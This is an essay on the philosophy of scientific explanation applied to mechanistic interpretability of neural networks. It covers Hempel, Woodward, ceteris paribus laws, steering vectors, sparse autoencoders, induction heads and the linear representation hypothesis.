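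ARC calls sampling inductive and its own approach deductive. Suppose a heuristic argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. ARC's algorithm would correct its estimate only for those 100 inputs, because it does not yet have an argument that the rest are similar. ARC wants the algorithm to find the reason for an average, and the sample shows only that there must be one.

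Heuristic arguments are hardly "deductive" in Hempel's sense. In the example with A and B, the first estimate was wrong although everything it was based on was true, which can't happen in a valid deduction. Heuristic arguments are more like I-S explanations, because a further fact can overturn either kind, as in the penicillin example.

But the premise about penicillin is a statistical law that doctors learned from patients, whereas the average output of a given network is a fixed mathematical quantity. The presumption of independence is only a rule for guessing that quantity before anyone has done the whole calculation. The presumption is often false for trained networks, because training makes their parts work together.

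Hempel also wanted the probability to be high, whereas ARC is especially interested in very low probabilities. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Nobody could find this out by sampling, but someone who knows the structure can calculate it by multiplying the three probabilities. If the catastrophe happened, the calculation wouldn't explain it by Hempel's standard.

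The Alignment Research Center (ARC) presents its main result so far, an estimation algorithm, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). The algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates how the averages, variances and correlations change from layer to layer, without ever running the network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, sometimes coming within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times too rare for sampling with a similar amount of arithmetic.

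These networks have random weights and haven't learned anything, so most correlations in them are negligible and the algorithm can ignore them. In a trained network, some complicated correlations matter a lot, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones. ARC hopes to collect this advice during training. In 2025 it made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, where only the second layer was trained.

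### How far this has got by late 2026

All these networks are tiny. The networks Gross and colleagues studied have about 8,300 weights. Those Yip and colleagues studied have a little over 200,000, but the proved limits apply only to the error in the MLP's integral, not to the accuracy of the whole network. ARC's random networks have about 330,000 weights. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger, with 30 million features.

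In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as a challenge to the field. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. That is far fewer than 8,300 because ARC has a stricter standard: a full explanation must yield an accurate estimate of how well the network performs. A proof that a network is right at least 95% of the time would fall far short of that standard if the network is actually right 99.92% of the time.

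Mathematicians increasingly use proof assistants such as Lean, programs that check every step of a proof. Gross and colleagues proved their theorems on paper and for exact real numbers, whereas an actual network rounds its numbers. They leave this gap to future work. Wu and colleagues point out that a program could turn the record of a calculation like theirs into a formal proof.

For years, researchers have used computers to prove things about trained networks, mostly that small changes to a particular input won't change the output. They usually work from the network's general design, without asking what algorithm it has learned. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for defining, running and verifying networks inside Lean, which helps ensure that a theorem is about the same network that people run. In *Power law graph attention* (2026), Lean checked many of the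 theorems about a new design for language models, but the appendix describes a property of the trained parts as "measured, not proved". Neither project uses a reverse-engineered circuit to produce a machine-checked theorem about what a trained language model does.

### When the derivation fails

Gross and colleagues write that the challenges in proofs "are in fact challenges in understanding networks". On this view, a weak guarantee means we have missed something. Sometimes that's right. Some of Wu and colleagues' networks didn't have the structure the account described, so the account was wrong for those networks. The original account of the pizza algorithm was incomplete because it left out the second frequency.

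But a guarantee can be weak even when the explanation is not at fault. Yip and colleagues prove a limit of 70% on an error that is really 5%, because their method of proof is crude, though their account of the MLP is nearly right. And if Gross and colleagues are right that some noise has no structure, that noise can weaken a guarantee even though there is nothing further to understand about it.

With a small network, we can tell these cases apart by running every input. If the account's approximations are close on all of them, the problem is with the proof; otherwise, the account is wrong or incomplete. Even then, the trouble may lie in how we describe the network. Researchers who studied modular multiplication found that networks seemed to use almost all frequencies at once, and thought the algorithm was less interpretable than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows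 that they had sorted the numbers in the wrong order. On a clock with seven hours, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, we can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. When researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network is again doing addition, this time on the exponents.

Nobody can run a language model on every prompt, but a sample of prompts is often enough to show that an account leaves something out, as it was for the uncorrected replacement model. Better proof techniques would not fix such an omission.

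A further difficulty in the Austin case is that a proof needs an exact statement. "The model names the right capital" is exact if we fix the wording of the prompt and vary only the state, but that leaves just 50 prompts, and the quickest proof is to run them all. A short proof would be worth having if it covered every prompt that asks for a state's capital, in any words and with any text before it. Nobody has defined that set of prompts, so there is not yet a theorem that the "Texas" and "say a capital" features could help prove.

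## Does a mechanistic explanation need a law, and can a law with exceptions serve?

The Dallas experiments seemed to explain something even though nobody could state a general theorem about "Texas" features. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones and the model answered "Sacramento", most readers would say they now knew why it had answered "Austin" before. Either Hempel was wrong to require a law, or the explanation relies on a law that nobody has mentioned.

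### The knee and the inkwell

In 1962 the philosopher Michael Scriven gave a counterexample to Hempel. Someone's knee hits a desk, and an inkwell tips over. "My knee did it" explains the spill, although it is a single sentence rather than an argument and mentions no law. Anyone who was in the room can be sure of it without knowing any physics.

Hempel replied that a causal claim tacitly contains a law. "My knee hit the desk, and then the inkwell tipped over" reports two events in order and might describe a coincidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel thought the word "caused" adds a claim that some regularity connects blows of this kind with inkwells tipping over. He thought causation itself needed explaining, and he explained it in terms of regularities. If we write the regularity out, we get an ordinary D-N argument.

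The philosopher James Woodward objects that the speaker usually doesn't know the law. Knees often hit desks without spilling ink, so the law would have to include the force of the blow, the weight of the desk, the shape of the inkwell and much else. If the explanation depends on a law that neither the speaker nor the listeners could state, it's hard to see how it helps any of them understand the spill.

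A defender of Hempel could answer that the law makes the explanation true, whether or not anyone knows the law. But then the explanation isn't elliptical in the way the butter explanation was, because people can't take an unknown law for granted.

In a neural network, the hidden law exists, because the weights give a true generalisation that covers every input and implies that "Austin" comes first. But the researchers didn't get their understanding from it. They would have drawn the same conclusion from the same swap if they could have performed it without seeing the weights. The hidden law also doesn't distinguish causes from coincidences. In the small network N, the weights also implied a regularity about the unit h₃, which had no effect on anything.

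### Causes without laws

Woodward holds that we explain an outcome by showing what it depends on. This requires a generalisation, but the generalisation doesn't have to be a law. It only has to be invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under some interventions. More exactly, a relation Y = f(X) is invariant if, for at least two values of X, Y would take the value given by f if an intervention set X to that value. An intervention is a change to X that affects other things only through X.

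The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) uses the gas law to illustrate invariance. The law is invariant if it holds for a gas at 30°C and would still hold if someone heated the gas to 40°C. "All golden spheres are less than a mile across" may be true of every golden sphere that has ever existed, but it isn't invariant, because a two-mile sphere of lead would stay the same size if someone turned it into gold.

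This test gives the right result for N. Switching off h₂ changes the output when both inputs are 1, and switching off h₃ never changes it. We can learn this without a law that covers other networks.

Invariance is a matter of degree. An equation for how water affects a plant's growth may hold over a wide range of amounts but fail for a plant at the bottom of a pond. In N, "turning x₂ on lowers the output" is a good basis for an explanation when x₁ is on, but it is false when x₁ is off.

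Mechanists look for parts and how they work together, so critics such as Woodward have accused them of implying that the gas law, which doesn't mention molecules, explains nothing. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, reply that this confuses two questions. Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer, and it pops. The gas law and the hairdryer explain why it popped. If we ask instead why gases expand when heated, the gas law only restates in symbols that they do, much as saying that a sleeping pill has a "dormitive virtue" only restates that it causes sleep. To answer this second question, we need the molecules.

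The same distinction applies to features. If we ask why the model said "Austin", a good answer can be that a certain feature was active and that its activity raises the scores of Texan cities. If we then ask why the feature raises those scores, "because it's a Texas feature" appeals to a dormitive virtue. A proper answer would describe the connections from the feature to the output.

Siegel and Craver add that many mechanists, Craver among them, accept Woodward's account of which causes are relevant. On their view, the two approaches complement each other, since Woodward's account covers the causes that come before an event and the mechanists add an account of how a thing works inside.

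### What interpretability researchers ask for

Most philosophical writing on interpretability follows Woodward and the mechanists. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner use Woodward's criterion that X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stayed fixed. They also write that a complete description of a language model as one giant mathematical function would be useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a particular context. Erasmus and colleagues thought such a description was a fine explanation, though hard to understand.

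Millière and Buckner also think that mechanistic explanations show us how to control a phenomenon in a way that explanations by laws do not. This seems too strong, because Anna can use the gas law to work out that heating a balloon with a hairdryer will pop it, even if she has never heard of molecules. A safer claim is that someone who knows the mechanism has more places to intervene.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and build the mechanists' view into the definition of the field. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they count an explanation as belonging to mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

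- It is model-level, so it leaves out the sampling software.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that are really in the network. A convenient fiction that happens to predict well doesn't qualify.
- It is falsifiable, so it yields predictions that could turn out wrong.
- It is causal-mechanistic. It goes step by step from cause to effect and leaves no unexplained gaps.

They contrast the last condition with explanation by general laws, such as when a linguist explains the structure of a language by citing laws of universal grammar, and with explanations that cite correlations or purposes. The ban on gaps is strict. The error nodes in the Dallas graph are gaps, and the frozen attention patterns arguably are too, so one of the field's best-known results may not fully meet the field's own definition.

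Yet in *Evaluating Explanations*, the companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi count lawfulness among the virtues of an explanation. An explanation has this virtue if it appeals to general laws or universal principles about neural networks, and it need not take Hempel's argument form. They see no conflict with the definition, because a law can help explain and unify what happens at the level of mechanisms. They call the choice between laws and mechanisms a false dichotomy, and Siegel and Craver's two questions about gases support this view.

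The field does badly by this measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give compact proofs the middle of three marks for lawfulness, and give both sparse autoencoders and circuits the lowest, because no general principle specifies which circuits a network will contain or how they relate to each other. They compare a researcher who catalogues all of a model's features to a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem and learns nothing about how beetles evolved.

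Their reason for valuing laws is less convincing. They define a virtue as a reliable sign that an explanation is true. But adding a law to an explanation adds a claim, which can't make the explanation more likely to be true. The law does give us more predictions to check. If the explanation passes those extra checks, it deserves more trust because it passed them, not because it includes a law.

### Other things being equal

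If researchers do look for laws, they will mostly find generalisations with exceptions. Here is an invented one:

> When feature F is active, the model names a Texan city, other things being equal.

Let F be a particular feature in a particular language model, and let "names" mean that the model gives the word the highest probability. The sentence is certainly false without its last four words. F will probably be active on "The governor of Texas signed the", and the model will continue with "bill".

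Philosophers call the qualification a ceteris paribus clause, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Economists and biologists depend on such clauses, and they are hard to avoid even in simple physics. In 1961 Canfield and Lehrer considered the law that a thread breaks if it carries a weight greater than it can bear. A magnet above the weight could keep the thread from breaking. We can add "and there is no magnet" to the law, but something else could also keep the thread from breaking, and the list of exceptions never ends. Nancy Cartwright turned this into an argument against Hempel, who doesn't allow false premises in an explanation. She argued that most laws are false without the clause, and that adding it may make them true but limits them to the few cases where conditions are right.

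The clause leads to a dilemma. If we replace it with a list of conditions, we will probably miss some, and the law will be false. If it means "unless something interferes", and "something interferes" means only that the law fails, the law is empty, because it holds except when it fails. The philosopher Marc Lange imagines someone who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile. After each failure the runner adds an exception, such as "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays in March", until it is clear that the runner never claimed anything.

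Gerhard Schurz separates two kinds of "other things being equal" clause that people often confuse. A *comparative* clause requires other factors to stay the same, whatever they are. "Other things being equal, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely" compares a driver with the same driver after another drink. An *exclusive* clause requires disturbing factors to be absent. "Other things being equal, planets move in ellipses" is true only if no other large body is pulling on the planet, and even a constant pull would make it false.

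The sentence about F is much easier to defend as a comparative claim, although it sounds exclusive. Suppose that on the prompt about the governor, "bill" has a score of 9 and "Austin" a score of 1, and that everything else is negligible. If F adds 3 to the score of every Texan city, "Austin" rises to 4. Its probability increases about twentyfold, from about 0.03% to about 0.7%, but the model still outputs "bill". So F can make Texan cities more likely, other things being equal, even when the model doesn't output one.

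Comparative claims are also easier to test. In a drug trial, researchers assign patients to two groups at random, which makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought of. With a network, researchers can run the same prompt twice and change only F. However, if F's effect depends on what else is active, as x₂'s did in N, even the comparative claim holds only in some contexts and needs an exclusive clause to specify them. Most of the philosophical debate is therefore about exclusive clauses.

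### Filling in the conditions

Jerry Fodor was interested in laws of psychology, such as the law that people try to do what they believe will get them what they want. A stroke can prevent this, and psychologists may be unable to describe what went wrong in psychological terms. Fodor suggested that the conditions missing from the law exist but belong to a more basic science, such as neurology.

Take the hedged law that A leads to B, other things being equal. On each occasion A takes some physical form, which Fodor calls its realiser. A further condition C *completes* the realiser if the two together guarantee B and neither does so alone. Fodor first defined the law as true if every realiser of A has a completer. Stephen Schiffer objected that very different brain states can realise the same belief, and that it would be surprising if they all had completers. Fodor then allowed a realiser to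 lack a completer for this law if it has completers in many other laws about A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this made it too easy for a law to be true. Thirst figures in many good laws, so the revised definition also made "thirsty people eat salt, other things being equal" true.

At first sight, Fodor's idea suits F better than it suits beliefs, because the more basic science is the arithmetic of the network, and we have all of it. F also has a huge number of realisers, since fixing how far a layer's activations point in one direction leaves the other directions free. Schiffer's worry, applied to F, is that some of these realisers have such a large component in another direction that the model wouldn't name a Texan city in any context.

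A worse problem appears if we change the sentence to "when F is active, the model names a vegetable, other things being equal". Some possible prompt surely contains a recipe in which F raises the probability of "okra" just above that of "shrimp". That context is a completer, because it and F together guarantee a vegetable and neither would do so alone. Fodor's first definition requires a completer for every realiser, but there is little reason to think that the sentence about cities would meet this requirement and the one about vegetables would not.

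Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compare the clause to a cheque. A person who asserts a hedged law promises that, whenever it fails, some other factor will explain the failure, and that there will be evidence for this factor besides the failure itself. If nobody can find such a factor, the promise is broken and the cheque bounces. This rule is useful because it stops researchers from explaining a failure by saying only that "something must have interfered".

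But the rule admits bad laws. John Earman and John Roberts considered the claim that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. A rubber ball doesn't, but its molecular structure explains why, and we have plenty of independent evidence for that structure. Schurz proved that Pietroski and Rey's conditions require little more than a deterministic, independently identifiable cause for every case.

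In a neural network, whenever F is active and the model fails to name a vegetable, researchers can read off the other activations and explain what it said instead. They could explain the exceptions just as well if the sentence about F mentioned cities instead of vegetables. So both replies make the sentence practically empty, and they do so because we know so much about the network.

### Tendencies

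John Stuart Mill denied that laws have exceptions. In his view, the real law of falling bodies is that heavy bodies *tend* to fall. A rising balloon has this tendency too, but the air pushes it up more strongly, so it is not an exception to the law. Hüttemann (2014) develops this idea in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, arguing that a hedged law attributes a disposition to a kind of system. Every system of that kind has the disposition, so the law needs no ceteris paribus clause.

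Earman and Roberts objected that a tendency can't explain what actually happens, since for all we know something stronger may be working against it. Hüttemann answers with the example of carbon monoxide, whose molecules vibrate and rotate at the same time. Physicists work out how a molecule would behave if it only vibrated and if it only rotated, then combine the two using a general rule of quantum mechanics. The molecule displays neither tendency fully, but the rule gives each one's exact contribution.

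It's also unclear when a disposition should show itself. Answering "when nothing interferes" would bring back the dilemma. Hüttemann says instead that it shows itself fully when the system is isolated from all other factors, interfering or not. No system is ever completely isolated, but we can get closer to isolation or calculate what would happen under it. For example, we could protect both Newton's first law and the rival claim that all bodies rotate unless forces prevent them from any counterexample by inventing a force. But if we weaken the magnetic field around a charged particle, its path becomes straighter and the particle doesn't start to spin, which supports Newton's law.

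This method also handles Woodward's counterexample to Pietroski and Rey's standard. By that standard, it is a law that all charged objects accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, other things being equal, and so is the same claim with any other number, because electric fields can explain every deviation. On Hüttemann's view, we have to ask what happens as the fields disappear. The acceleration goes to zero, so only the claim with zero acceleration counts as a law.

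For F, the sentence becomes "F tends to make the model name a Texan city". In our example, F contributed 3 points to each Texan city and contributions were added together, so the sentence is true even when the model says "bill". It would be false if F's contribution were zero or negative.

Isolation makes little sense for a feature. A comet without the sun would fly in a straight line, but F without the rest of the network produces no words. Contributions also don't always add up simply. In N, x₂ raises the output on its own, so by Hüttemann's standard it has a tendency to raise the output even when x₁ is on and x₂ lowers it. A rule for combining the two inputs gives the right answer, but that rule is just the complete computation. Hüttemann admits that there are probably no exact laws of composition outside fundamental physics and says that local rules would do. An attribution graph provides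 a local rule for a single prompt, since the influences in it add up once the attention patterns are frozen.

### What normally happens

Schurz thinks that in biology, psychology and the social sciences the clause means "normally". For example, "birds can normally fly" implies that most birds can fly, which is easy to check. In his view, such laws hold because natural selection removes creatures that don't usually function properly, and something similar happens to institutions and tools. Some sparrows could be flightless, but if most were, the species would soon die out.

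Suppose F is active at 10,000 places in a large sample of ordinary text, and at 400 of them the model's first choice is a Texan city. Then the sentence about F is false on Schurz's reading, because 4% isn't "most". In a set of geography questions the share might be 90%, and the sentence would be true of those. So on this reading the sentence has real content only once we have said which texts we mean. The same problem came up with John Jones and the penicillin.

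Schurz's explanation may not carry over to networks, even though training is also a kind of selection. Training favours weights that predict the next word well, and the next word in a text about Texas is rarely a city. If training gave F a normal job, it is probably to help predict whatever words go with Texas.

Wolfgang Spohn also reads the clause as "other things being normal", but he takes normal conditions to be the ones a person expects, or at least doesn't rule out. His example is Hooke's law, which says that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. The law fails if someone overstretches the spring or heats one end, but people who make springs properly and handle them with the usual care can rely on it. In the same way, a researcher who works only with geography questions could reasonably believe the sentence about F. A colleague who studies legal documents could just as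 reasonably reject it, and they wouldn't be disagreeing about any fact about the network. This is a sensible account of how people use rules of thumb, but we want the missing premise in an explanation of "Austin" to depend on the network and not on what its investigators are used to.

### Letting the mechanism decide

In *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, Strevens (2012) proposes that the clause "other things being equal" refers to a mechanism. When scientists say that ravens are black, other things being equal, they are referring to the natural process that colours ravens, which Strevens calls the target mechanism, even if they know nothing about how it works. The hedged sentence is true if being a raven leads to being black through this mechanism whenever the conditions required for it to operate are present and nothing blocks it or undoes its effects.

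So scientists often don't fully know what their hypotheses cover. Suppose they find a population of grey ravens and conclude that the hypothesis that ravens are black is false. Decades later they learn that a pollutant had been blocking the birds' pigment. Strevens thinks they would then say that the grey ravens had never been counterexamples, although nobody could have listed that pollutant as an exception when the birds were found.

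This doesn't make the hypothesis empty, because the target mechanism might have turned out to make ravens grey. Another of Strevens's examples is the belief of many post-war economists that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. In the 1970s both rose. The mechanism those economists described works only while people's expectations about inflation stay constant. But they were talking about the actual economies of the time, where expectations could easily change, so their hypothesis was false even with the clause.

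For F, we could identify the target mechanism as whatever leads from F to the answer in the capital questions where we first noticed it. The sentence is true if this mechanism, when it runs undisturbed, ranks a Texan city first. "The governor of Texas signed the" is no counterexample, because the mechanism presumably needs a context that calls for a city. The sentence is false if F only promotes Texan things in general, such as rivers and football teams, and the cities came from elsewhere, such as the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". This account also correctly makes the sentence about vegetables false, because the mechanism in those examples doesn't lead to vegetables.

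Sometimes a hypothesis has no single target. Doctors who said that diabetes causes high blood sugar were talking about two diseases without knowing it, since some patients don't produce insulin and others can't use it properly. Strevens thinks such a hypothesis can still be useful. The problem is worse if the cases have nothing in common. The symptoms that Victorian doctors diagnosed as "hysteria" had all sorts of causes, so "hysteria causes insomnia" wasn't about any mechanism and was neither true nor false. If F turned out to do unrelated things in different contexts, the sentence about it would have the same defect.

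Strevens's account seems the best of these for interpretability, but it reverses Hempel's order. For Strevens, two cases involve the same mechanism if they have the same causal explanation. So we need at least the outline of an explanation before we can tell which cases the hedged law covers, and we can't complete the explanation by looking up the law as an independent premise.

A generalisation with exceptions can still be a check on an explanation. Let's say that an explanation *meshes* with a generalisation if the case falls under the generalisation and the mechanism in the explanation fits what makes the generalisation hold in some cases and fail in others. An explanation of "Austin" that cites F meshes with our generalisation if the same mechanism operates in the other cases where F leads to a Texan city, and breaks down or never starts in the cases where F doesn't. An explanation that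 cited a causally idle unit like h₃ would fail this test even if the unit was active in all the right cases.

Some exceptions to a law arise from how a system's parts happen to be arranged, without any outside interference. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Minutis Rectis Laws*, calls laws with such exceptions *minutis rectis*, "the details being right". His example is an ice cube in hot water. It is physically possible, though extremely unlikely, that the molecules move in such a way that the ice grows and the water gets hotter. The law that entropy doesn't decrease would then fail, even though nothing outside the glass had disturbed it. Ecologists' equations for population growth have exceptions of both kinds. A cull is outside interference, but a population can also decline merely because its members happen to be in the wrong places.

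A law about F may well have exceptions like this. "F is active" describes an enormous number of network states, and some of them could lead to an odd answer without any second feature that we could sensibly call an interferer. The clause "unless something interferes" doesn't cover these cases. They are also a problem for Woodward, because when we intervene to set F to a certain strength, we can't rule out that the resulting state is one of the odd ones. Fenton-Glynn prefers to treat such laws as approximations to laws about probabilities.

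### Doing without the clause

In 1999, Earman and Roberts found no persuasive account of what makes a hedged law true or of how evidence could count for or against it, and called the situation "a royal mess". On their view, "other things being equal" marks a statement as unfinished. The sentence about F would then resemble what Hempel called an explanation sketch. It would point to something worth investigating but couldn't serve as a premise.

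Woodward also rejects hedged laws but thinks we can explain without them. Instead of hedging, we can state the range in which the relation holds. For F, we might say: "On questions of the form 'the capital of the state containing this city is', for cities in Texas, the model puts a Texan city first when F has its normal strength and doesn't when F is at zero." This sentence has no escape clause and could easily be false. If it's true, it supports a claim about what would have happened without F, which is most of what we wanted from a law.

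Lange objects that Woodward's requirement is too weak, since a relation needs to hold for only two values of F to be minimally invariant. The objection seems right if the question is whether the relation deserves to be called a law. A relation that holds for two settings of one feature on one prompt is closer to a record of an experiment than to a law. But Woodward doesn't need the word "law", and he can say that the relation becomes more useful as its range grows.

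Whether a failure counts against a generalisation also depends on its use. Woodward notes that economists want their generalisations about self-interested behaviour to survive a change in prices, but don't mind that brain surgery could make people unselfish. Similarly, someone who wants to know why the model output "Austin" needn't worry about what F does in recipes. But someone who wants to use F to monitor all the model's conversations has to measure how far the relation extends.

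## Which generalisations about neural networks hold, and with what exceptions?

The sentence about F and Texan cities was fictional, but researchers have tested many real generalisations about neural networks and counted the exceptions to several. These generalisations range from claims about one feature in one model to claims about nearly all networks of a certain design.

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) lists four ways in which explanations of language models differ: the level of organisation they describe, their mode of analysis, the stretch of time they cover and their "scope of generalization". Scope has more than one dimension, because a claim may hold for every prompt but only one model, or for every model but only one kind of prompt. So for each generalisation we have to ask what it covers, when it applies and what should then happen.

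### Strengthening a feature

Steering experiments test claims of the form "strengthening feature F in this model raises behaviour B". A common way to find a suitable direction is contrastive activation addition, which starts from questions with two possible answers. If the behaviour is honesty, one question might be "Is the sky often blue?", to which "Yes" is the honest answer. Researchers record a layer's activations a with each answer in place and subtract one from the other. Averaging the differences over many questions gives the steering vector s:

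s = average of [a(question + matching answer) − a(question + other answer)]

They then ask the model a new question and add λs to its activations, where λ sets the strength. The steering has worked if the matching answer becomes more likely relative to the other, even if the model's choice stays the same.

Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering often backfires. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of questions about the model's personality, political and ethical attitudes, and potentially dangerous behaviour. Steering worked on average, but it moved the scores the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and on between 3% and 50% of the questions in individual sets.

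Other things were equal in these comparisons, so the claim needs some further condition to specify which questions it covers.

Braun and colleagues offer a partial reason for the exceptions. Suppose three training questions give differences of +2, +2 and −1 along some axis. The steering vector is their average, +1, so it pushes the right way for the first two questions and the wrong way for the third. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better for behaviours whose differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less. Braun (2026) concludes in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that a single direction is often too simple to capture how the model represents a behaviour. These findings help predict which behaviours will have many exceptions, but they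 are less help in predicting which questions will be exceptions.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines the prompts on which steering failed to make the target the model's top choice. In the most common type of failure, 30% to 90% of cases depending on the group of tests, the prompt's activations pointed away from the steering direction. In another 10% to 27%, the network was so sensitive to small disturbances that steering had almost no systematic effect. The paper takes the first type to mean that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. That conclusion seems premature, since the model might encode the concept along another direction.

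Increasing the steering strength removes exceptions but creates new ones, because the relation breaks down at high strengths, as Hooke's law does under large forces. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts barely responded at normal strength. Setting λ to 8 almost always shifted the scores, but the text often became incoherent or wandered off topic.

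The same experiments also cast doubt on what the vectors represent. For six of the seven behaviours with published results, the vector that most often pushed the model in the intended direction came from data for a different behaviour. For myopia (a preference for quick rewards), the best vector came from a dataset about corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) and was almost perpendicular to the myopia vector.

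Features from sparse autoencoders did poorly in evaluations in 2025. *AxBench* (2025) compares ways of getting a model to work a given concept into its answers, and even simple methods worked better than turning up a feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the test underestimated the features. When they chose and labelled the features with their own procedure, which uses labelled examples, the results came close to those of LoRA, a form of further training that takes relatively little compute.

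There is a risk of circularity here, because features selected for raising B can be expected to raise B. But the features still did surprisingly well when Jørgensen and Hansen used only the parts of their procedure that rely on interpreting them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, avoid the problem in a similar way, by picking single neurons based on what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons steered about as well as trained vectors did.

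### The same task, another training run

A feature or circuit might be peculiar to one set of weights. To find out, researchers train the same architecture again from a different random initialisation.

Networks trained on the same small exact task often learn the same general method, but the details vary. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks for combining rearrangements all seemed to use matrices from the same family, but which matrices a network used, and the order in which it learned them, varied from run to run. Similarly, the clock network used frequency 35 and four others, but a network trained from another random start will usually use a different set, and some networks use the pizza algorithm instead.

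It is roughly true that networks trained on this task turn numbers into angles, but false that they use frequency 35. Even claims about the method have exceptions, such as the rearrangement networks that didn't fit Wu and colleagues' account.

Even when researchers keep the network the same and retrain only the dictionary, they can get different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, varying only their random starting points. When each dictionary had 131,000 features, only about 30% appeared in both. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* likewise reports that teams mapping the same model got different results.

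The network had not changed, so these exceptions come from the method of description. In a related effect called feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues think this is a problem only for people who assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level, and choose among them according to what they want to explain.

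This answer works well for splitting, because a "Texas" feature and a "Texan law" feature can both be real patterns, just as a country and its provinces can both be real places. It is less convincing for the 70%, unless someone can show how features in one dictionary translate into combinations of features in the other. Until then, "language models have a feature for X" is a risky generalisation from one dictionary. The causal claim about a single prompt is safer, because if steering along a direction turned "Austin" into "Sacramento", it did so whether or not a second dictionary contains that direction.

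### The same mechanism in other models

The best-supported generalisation about circuits in many models concerns induction heads. An attention head is one of several units in a layer that move information between tokens. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Pemberton" and, a page later, reaches "Mrs" again. (Let's treat the surname as a single token.) An induction head makes "Pemberton" more likely in two steps:

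1. A head in an earlier layer gives each token's position information about the token before it. The position of "Pemberton" now contains the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to the position that contains this information, finds "Pemberton" there and raises its score.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports induction heads in all the models studied that had at least two layers, up to 13 billion weights. The heads appeared during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using the earlier part of a text. Models with one layer never developed them.

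The mechanism explains this exception. The second step uses the first step's output, so the two can't happen in the same layer. The mechanism also explains why "Mrs" sometimes leads to something else. If the story has mentioned three married women, the head has three candidates, and the rest of the network may favour a different one.

Olsson and colleagues also make the bolder claim that induction heads account for most of what a model learns from its prompt. Their evidence is strong for small models without MLPs but mostly correlational for large models.

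Different networks may share even some of their irregularities. *Signal in the Noise* studies pairs of features that have unrelated meanings but interfere with each other inside a model. Interventions based on interference patterns shared by two small models had predictable effects on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights and on a Gemma model. This result would be surprising if superposition packed concepts together at random. It suggests that some exceptions to "the Texas feature promotes Texan things" may follow a rule that holds in many models.

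### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is broader still. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that every concept a network represents has a direction in activation space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the activations extend in that direction. Nearly all work on steering and sparse autoencoders relies on some version of it.

The clock network is a counterexample to the strong form because its sines and cosines place the numbers on a circle, which needs two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports similar circles in language models for the days of the week and the months of the year. A circle suits the months because December is next to January, and a straight line would put them at opposite ends.

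How much this matters depends on what "linear" means. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, takes it to mean mainly that a network combines concepts by adding their patterns and strengthens a concept by scaling up its pattern. Circles are compatible with this property, and most interpretability work could accommodate them. If the property failed, however, researchers would be "back to the drawing board".

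The generalisation that networks represent features as directions, with a larger scale meaning more of the same feature, has failed in at least one case. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, an older design, to repeat a list. The smallest networks recorded an item's place in the list by the scale of its pattern, so scaling the pattern up changed the place it represented. Larger networks solved the task with separate directions.

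Braun's steering failures might be further counterexamples to the linear hypothesis, but they might instead result from a bad label. A set of questions about "corrigibility" may involve several concepts, each with its own direction. An average over them would be unreliable for the same reason that "diabetes" was an unreliable term when it covered two diseases, and the failures would then not count against the linear hypothesis.

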